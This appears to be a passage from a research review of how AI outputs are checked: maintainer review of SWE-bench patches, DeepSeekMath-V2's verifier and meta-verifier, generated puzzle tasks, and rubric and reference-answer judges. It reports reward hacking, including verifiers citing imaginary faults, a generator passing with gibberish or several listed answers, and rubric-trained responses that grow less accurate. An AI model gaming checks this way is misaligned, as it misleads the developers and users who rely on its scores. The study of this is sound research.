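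In the later, larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

Reviewers are therefore strict or inconsistent even with good patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, the model scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the tests' scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

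METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the comparison, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark have similar lengths, but the estimate is clearly shorter when maintainers judge the work.

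Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke something else, and the tests missed it. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, so they are false positives only if "correct" means ready to merge.

The gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. Two of the three projects had only one reviewer, so the difference could come from the project or the reviewer. The tests seldom rejected valid patches. In a small check, METR found that they had done so on one of 27 issues. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a patch to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other good solutions.

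METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and none of the feedback that human contributors usually get, and all five models are now old. More recent evidence suggests some quality gap remains. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged patches by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a patch later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' patches. Agents and people may work on different kinds of change, which could explain part of this difference. But maintainers had approved all of these patches, so even their review misses faults.

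A benchmark can cover more of what maintainers want if the maintainers write it down. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers each built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours per task. They combined tests with written criteria for quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Cognition acknowledges that grading against such criteria is subjective.

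### From expert grades to model grades

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language is a borderline case. Experts mostly agree on whether it is right, but no program can check it directly. LeanPRM has a model also write each proof in Lean, which a program can check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with human grades instead.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts graded a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error. Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ is the verifier's, the reward for a correctly formatted report is

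1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward, like other rewards for a right verdict, while giving a bad reason, such as an imaginary fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Experts also supplied its first labels, by grading the verifier's reports. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with an invented reason could earn nothing.

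The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ones. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks by models:

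1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report that lists a fault several times. The report counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

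Generating repeated reports works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a fault in 30% of its reports, the chance that at least one of eight reports includes the fault is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If it detects a subtler fault only 1% of the time, even 64 reports have a 47% chance of including it. If the verifier never detects the fault, no number of reports will help.

A grade of 1 from this procedure means that the models found no fault they could confirm. A checker's label doesn't depend on the models' judgment. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step even if every copy of the verifier accepts it, and an answer key likewise rejects a wrong number. Checkers also make mistakes, for example when a test suite is thin or a translation is bad, but those mistakes don't come from the verifier's own blind spots. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, if the verifier can't detect a fault in a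 proof, the proof is labeled "correct" and the verifier then trains on that label, which could make it worse at detecting such faults in the next round.

The automatic labels are still useful because they draw on standards the models learned from experts in earlier rounds, and because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement.

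Experts also graded the finished system's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results suggest the approach is sound for contest proofs over two rounds without experts. Errors would have more chance to build up over many more rounds or on research mathematics.

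### Extending checks to more work

One way to get more checkable work is to generate it. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 programs that create problems and check the answers, in areas such as algebra, geometry, logic, graph theory and games. Developers can adjust the difficulty and generate practically unlimited problems. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 such programs.

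With these tasks, the label doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but the answers are seldom useful. *RLVE* gives the example of sorting a list, which a sorting program does faster and more reliably than a language model. The training is worthwhile only if the model learns a way of reasoning that helps with other work. The checker also has to test the whole task, as Helff and colleagues' train puzzles showed.

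Another way is to divide a task between a program and a model. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 22,000 instructions, each with 6.2 requirements on average. A language model wrote short programs to check requirements about length, format and keywords, and a manual review found almost no errors in these programs. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged the other requirements, such as style. The reward was the average of the program's result and the model's.

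Before training, Peng and colleagues tested several checking methods on pairs of responses. Each method had to pick the response that followed the instruction better. The table shows how often three of the methods picked correctly.

| Method | One response breaks a rule on length, format or keywords | One response breaks a rule on style or content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
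| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the lower figures presumably count ties as failures. Programs are much better than the model at counting words and finding keywords, and the model is better at judging style. Even combined, they fail on two in five pairs, and the labels for style and content are only as accurate as the model's judgments.

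The combined reward still worked well in training, raising one model's score on IFEval from 68.4% to 84.5%. IFEval contains only instructions that a program can check, so this result is weak evidence about the part that QwQ-32B judged. On two benchmarks with a wider range of requirements, the same model gained 6.6 and 9 points.

Some questions have a known answer that is too wordy for a rule to match, which is one reason rule-based checkers reject so many correct answers to science questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models compare the end of each response with a reference answer. Their questions came from school mathematics and college exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. To make the comparison with less compute, they trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, then used it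 to reward a generator. The table shows the generator's accuracy on the college questions.

| Training examples | Rewarded by a rule | Rewarded by the trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

More training improved results with the verifier but worsened them with the rule. The rule accepted any response that contained the reference answer, so a generator could pass by listing several possible answers, which might explain the decline.

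In this method an expert supplies the answer, but a model decides whether a response matches it. Qwen2.5-72B supplied the verdicts for training the verifier and also graded the final tests, so the generator may partly have learned to produce what that model accepts. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). That is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues' generator learned to pass with gibberish even though its verifier also had the answer key.

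Open-ended questions in medicine and science often have no single reference answer, so a model grades each response against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained generators against a weak judge and a strong one, and compared the judges' verdicts with those of three leading models. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% as training went on with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

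Mahmoud and colleagues asked models to compare overall quality without the rubric. The models preferred the generator's responses from before training, even when the strong judge had supplied the reward. The trained generator covered more of the rubric's points but was less accurate and less concise. The rubric had the same kind of gap as a specification without clause 3, because the generator could satisfy every criterion and still miss what the person wanted.

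### How much real work could a program check?

Su and colleagues also found that 60.3% of the mathematics questions in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could verify. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

The share of real AI use that has an automatic check, which neither figure measures, is probably lower than 45.4%. People write exam questions to be graded, whereas much of what they ask of AI, such as advice or a draft of an email, has no stored answer. However, real use also includes a lot of programming, where tests are common.

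A count of whole requests could also mislead. Every issue in SWE-bench Verified has tests and would count as checkable, yet METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. A more useful count would record which parts of each request a program can check and how much the other parts matter to the requester. The count would matter less if a verifier trained on checkable work could also judge other work, but whether it can is an open question.
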